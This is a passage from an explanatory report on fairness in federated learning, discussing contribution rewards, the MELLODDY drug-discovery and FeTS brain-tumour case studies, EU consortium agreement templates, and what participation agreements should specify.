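Taik and colleagues also object that rewarding contribution often protects the system from free riders more than it protects the people the system serves. They would treat free riding as a security problem. Security researchers often acknowledge that they may mistake an honest client for an attacker, and build in ways to correct this. Designers of contribution-based schemes frequently treat the penalty for contributing little as fair in itself, even if the client lacked resources.

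Few of these schemes have been tested under realistic conditions. Of the 26 papers on contribution fairness that Taik and colleagues reviewed, only one ran experiments with data relevant to its stated application. Most researchers split standard datasets into artificial clients, which differ in their data but have the same computers, budgets and motives.

Harm can also arise before the server calculates any weights. A large model may not run on an old phone, and a strict deadline can exclude clients with slow connections. Noise added to protect privacy can reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Taik and colleagues therefore want designers to ask questions at every stage.

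| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Defining the task | Who is the model for, and whose outcomes matter? |
| Choosing the starting model | Could it disadvantage clients with few resources or underrepresented data? |
| Selecting clients | Are some less likely to take part, and do the rules exclude anyone? |
| Combining updates | Who will miss the deadline, and how do the weights affect the intended kind of fairness? |
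| Testing | Which measures matter, for whom, on which data, and how often? |
| Rewarding clients | What does taking part cost them, and how would rewards change participation and power? |
| Protecting privacy | What are the side effects, and does everyone get equal protection? |
| Detecting attackers | Would excluding an honest client do more harm than missing an attacker? |

An engineer could object that a server can only optimise a number, and "whose outcomes matter?" doesn't provide one. Taik and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that the usual definitions give engineers workable objectives, and they call for more detailed measurements, including performance, dropout and results for different groups of people. The questions help a federation choose its measures, which then show whether it has met its aims. But Taik and colleagues offer no method for weighing one harm against another,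 so someone still has to make that judgement.

### MELLODDY: a shared core and private outputs

MELLODDY was a three-year project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in the body. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the pharmaceutical industry, supported it. World Pharma Today put the budget at €18.4 million, of which the companies contributed €10 million. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's scientific paper, reports that the data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements.

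*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that gave all ten companies the same "trunk", regardless of how much each contributed. The trunk is the part of the network that processes a molecule's structure. Each company personalised the model by adding its own private "head", which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's laboratory tests.

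Every data point had the same weight in training, so companies with more data influenced the trunk more. The partners also tried schemes that made their influence more equal, but chose the standard weights because they gave better results. They did not score contributions, which would have been difficult because secure aggregation hid each company's update from the server. Oldenhof and colleagues note that the lack of scores would matter if the partners sold the model and had to divide the proceeds. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on the EU's research website CORDIS, mentions plans for a paid service offering the technology to other companies.

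All ten companies got better models than they had trained alone, but the gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports improvements of 4 per cent for classification and 2 per cent for numerical predictions. These are shares of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, so a classification model that scored 0.70 alone would reach about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models gave confident predictions grew more, by 10 per cent according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12 per cent according to the later review.

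These are averages over many tasks, so the shared model could still be worse than a company's own model for a particular laboratory test. MELLODDY let a company choose the best model for each task from its standalone and federated models, so the company could keep using its own wherever sharing didn't help.

Oldenhof and colleagues report the gains as a distribution over the ten companies without naming them. Readers can check whether every company benefited and how much the gains varied, but they can't match gains to contributions, so they can't tell whether the companies that contributed more also gained more.

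The companies had considerable control over the rules. They jointly approved the data preparation manual, and all of them signed off on the platform after an outside security audit. At least three companies then had to review every change to the code.

### FeTS: one public model

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, led by the University of Pennsylvania according to *OpenFL*, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative used data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites supplied public data for a starting model, 49 took part in the federated training, and six provided data only for testing.

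The researchers released the final model publicly, so every site could use the same model and none got an exclusive benefit from contributing. On test cases from the participating sites, the model's overlap with the experts' outlines was 16 to 33 per cent higher than the starting model's, depending on the part of the tumour.

Those figures pool the cases from all the sites and use the public starting model as the baseline, so they don't show whether each hospital did better than it would have with a standalone model. The researchers trained separate models at the four largest sites, but they compared the final model with those four combined, and it wasn't significantly better.

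FeTS also shows how hard it can be to reward contribution fairly. The final model used more than twice as many cases as a preliminary version, including data from two of the largest sites, but was not significantly better on scans from outside the training group. A score based on that comparison would have given the later sites almost no credit. Their data may have been good but arrived too late to make a difference, because the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts. Pati and colleagues say the field needs a general way to measure what each site contributes.

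The model hardly improved during training at one hospital, Site 48, and the researchers later found mistakes in the outlines the site had supplied. A contribution score might have exposed the problem sooner, but penalising the site wouldn't have corrected its labels. The study gave hospitals detailed instructions, software and training sessions to prevent such mistakes. The four largest sites were specialist cancer centres with experienced research laboratories, so good labels may reflect a site's resources as much as its effort.

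The study required four types of MRI scan and left out any patient who lacked one of them. A hospital that couldn't routinely perform all four would have had fewer cases to contribute, no matter how fairly the server treated the cases it did contribute.

The central team defined the task and the labelling rules. The hospitals' ethics boards approved the use of hospital data, and the hospitals' security teams could inspect the code. In hindsight, Pati and colleagues recommend settling governance before a project starts.

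### Newer arrangements

Pharmaceutical companies have since tried other arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, a platform through which Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of the models it owns if they let Lilly train the models on their data. The article also describes FAITE, a pilot in which five companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and other biological drugs.

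In another project, five companies jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Apheris supplied the technology, and its account, *Federated Learning*, reports that the joint model did better than the public version and any single company's model in the comparison. The result is encouraging, but Apheris has an interest in presenting its product well.

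### What official guidance covers

Model contracts for European health partnerships deal with some of these questions. The *Model Consortium Agreement for IMI2 actions* (2016) is a template from EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's trade federation, for the programme that funded MELLODDY. It makes many clauses on ownership and access non-negotiable, though MELLODDY's partners could have agreed their own terms elsewhere. "Fair and reasonable conditions" for access may include payment or free use, and can depend on the value of the results. The template also defines each member's share of a project by the value of its total contribution, which isn't the same as how much its data improve a model.

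EFPIA's *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025) is the template for the successor programme, the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI). Under it, members promise reasonable efforts but don't guarantee success. A member that leaves must return any public funding beyond its accepted costs.

Projects in this programme also have a legal duty to share their results openly and in reusable form as soon as possible, according to IHI's *Dissemination of Results*. This makes it harder to reward contributors with exclusive access. IHI's *Data Sharing Playbook* (2024) covers how to negotiate agreements but doesn't focus on how members use the results after a project ends, when many of the benefits may arise.

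These provisions mainly concern ownership, access and money. A hospital could have full rights to a shared model and still find it less accurate than its own model.

Under the 2016 template, a general assembly decides policy and strategy, but its voting rule can reproduce the conflict between the two kinds of fairness. If the four hospitals in the X-ray example had votes in proportion to their images, the Pakistani hospital would hold 56 per cent and could decide everything alone. With one vote each, the three smaller hospitals could outvote it. Agreeing on a principle before anyone has calculated contribution scores would help, because members would know less about which rule favours them. Patients would have no vote under either voting rule, and Taik and colleagues argue that affected communities should help shape the design.

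### What a participation agreement would have to specify

*The future of digital health with federated learning* notes that federations need agreements on scope, aims and technology, which can be hard to define because the field is new. An agreement would need several more precise terms before anyone could check either kind of fairness.

A group that promises to reward contribution should first specify the contribution measure, the test data and who calculates the scores, because the promise means little without these details. If clients calculate their own scores, someone must also be able to verify them.

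The standalone baseline needs equal care, because a poorly trained local model makes any federation look good. MELLODDY used the same basic software for standalone and federated models. It chose the settings using 60 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for evaluation, then retrained the models on that 80 per cent and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. It trained the last versions on all the data, which left none for testing, so the partners could only assume that these were better still. An agreement should therefore specify which version counts.

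Members also need results for each client, and preferably for each patient group within a client. Competing companies may not want to publish these, but an independent auditor could compare each member's contribution, standalone score and final score in confidence. The agreement would have to state how rewards should rise with contributions for contribution fairness, and the largest acceptable gap between clients for cross-client fairness.

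A minimum benefit could simply be a promise that no member ends up with a worse model than its own. The promise must allow for chance in the test results. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and a hospital tests it on 100 patients, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points, so the hospital can't reliably detect a gain of one point. Since members are unlikely to guarantee success, the agreement should also cover what happens if the benefit doesn't appear. The hospital might keep using its own model, as MELLODDY's companies could for individual tasks, or receive an adapted model or compensation.

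Finally, a right to leave should specify the notice period, any costs and whether the departing member keeps the latest model. A member may feel forced to stay if leaving means losing all access, but if departing members keep everything, others may be tempted to leave as soon as the model is good enough. Leaving can also expose secrets, because an attacker who compares the combined model before and after a company's departure might work out that a particular molecule came from that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting members join or leave only in groups, which protects their data but may make a dissatisfied member wait for others to leave with it.
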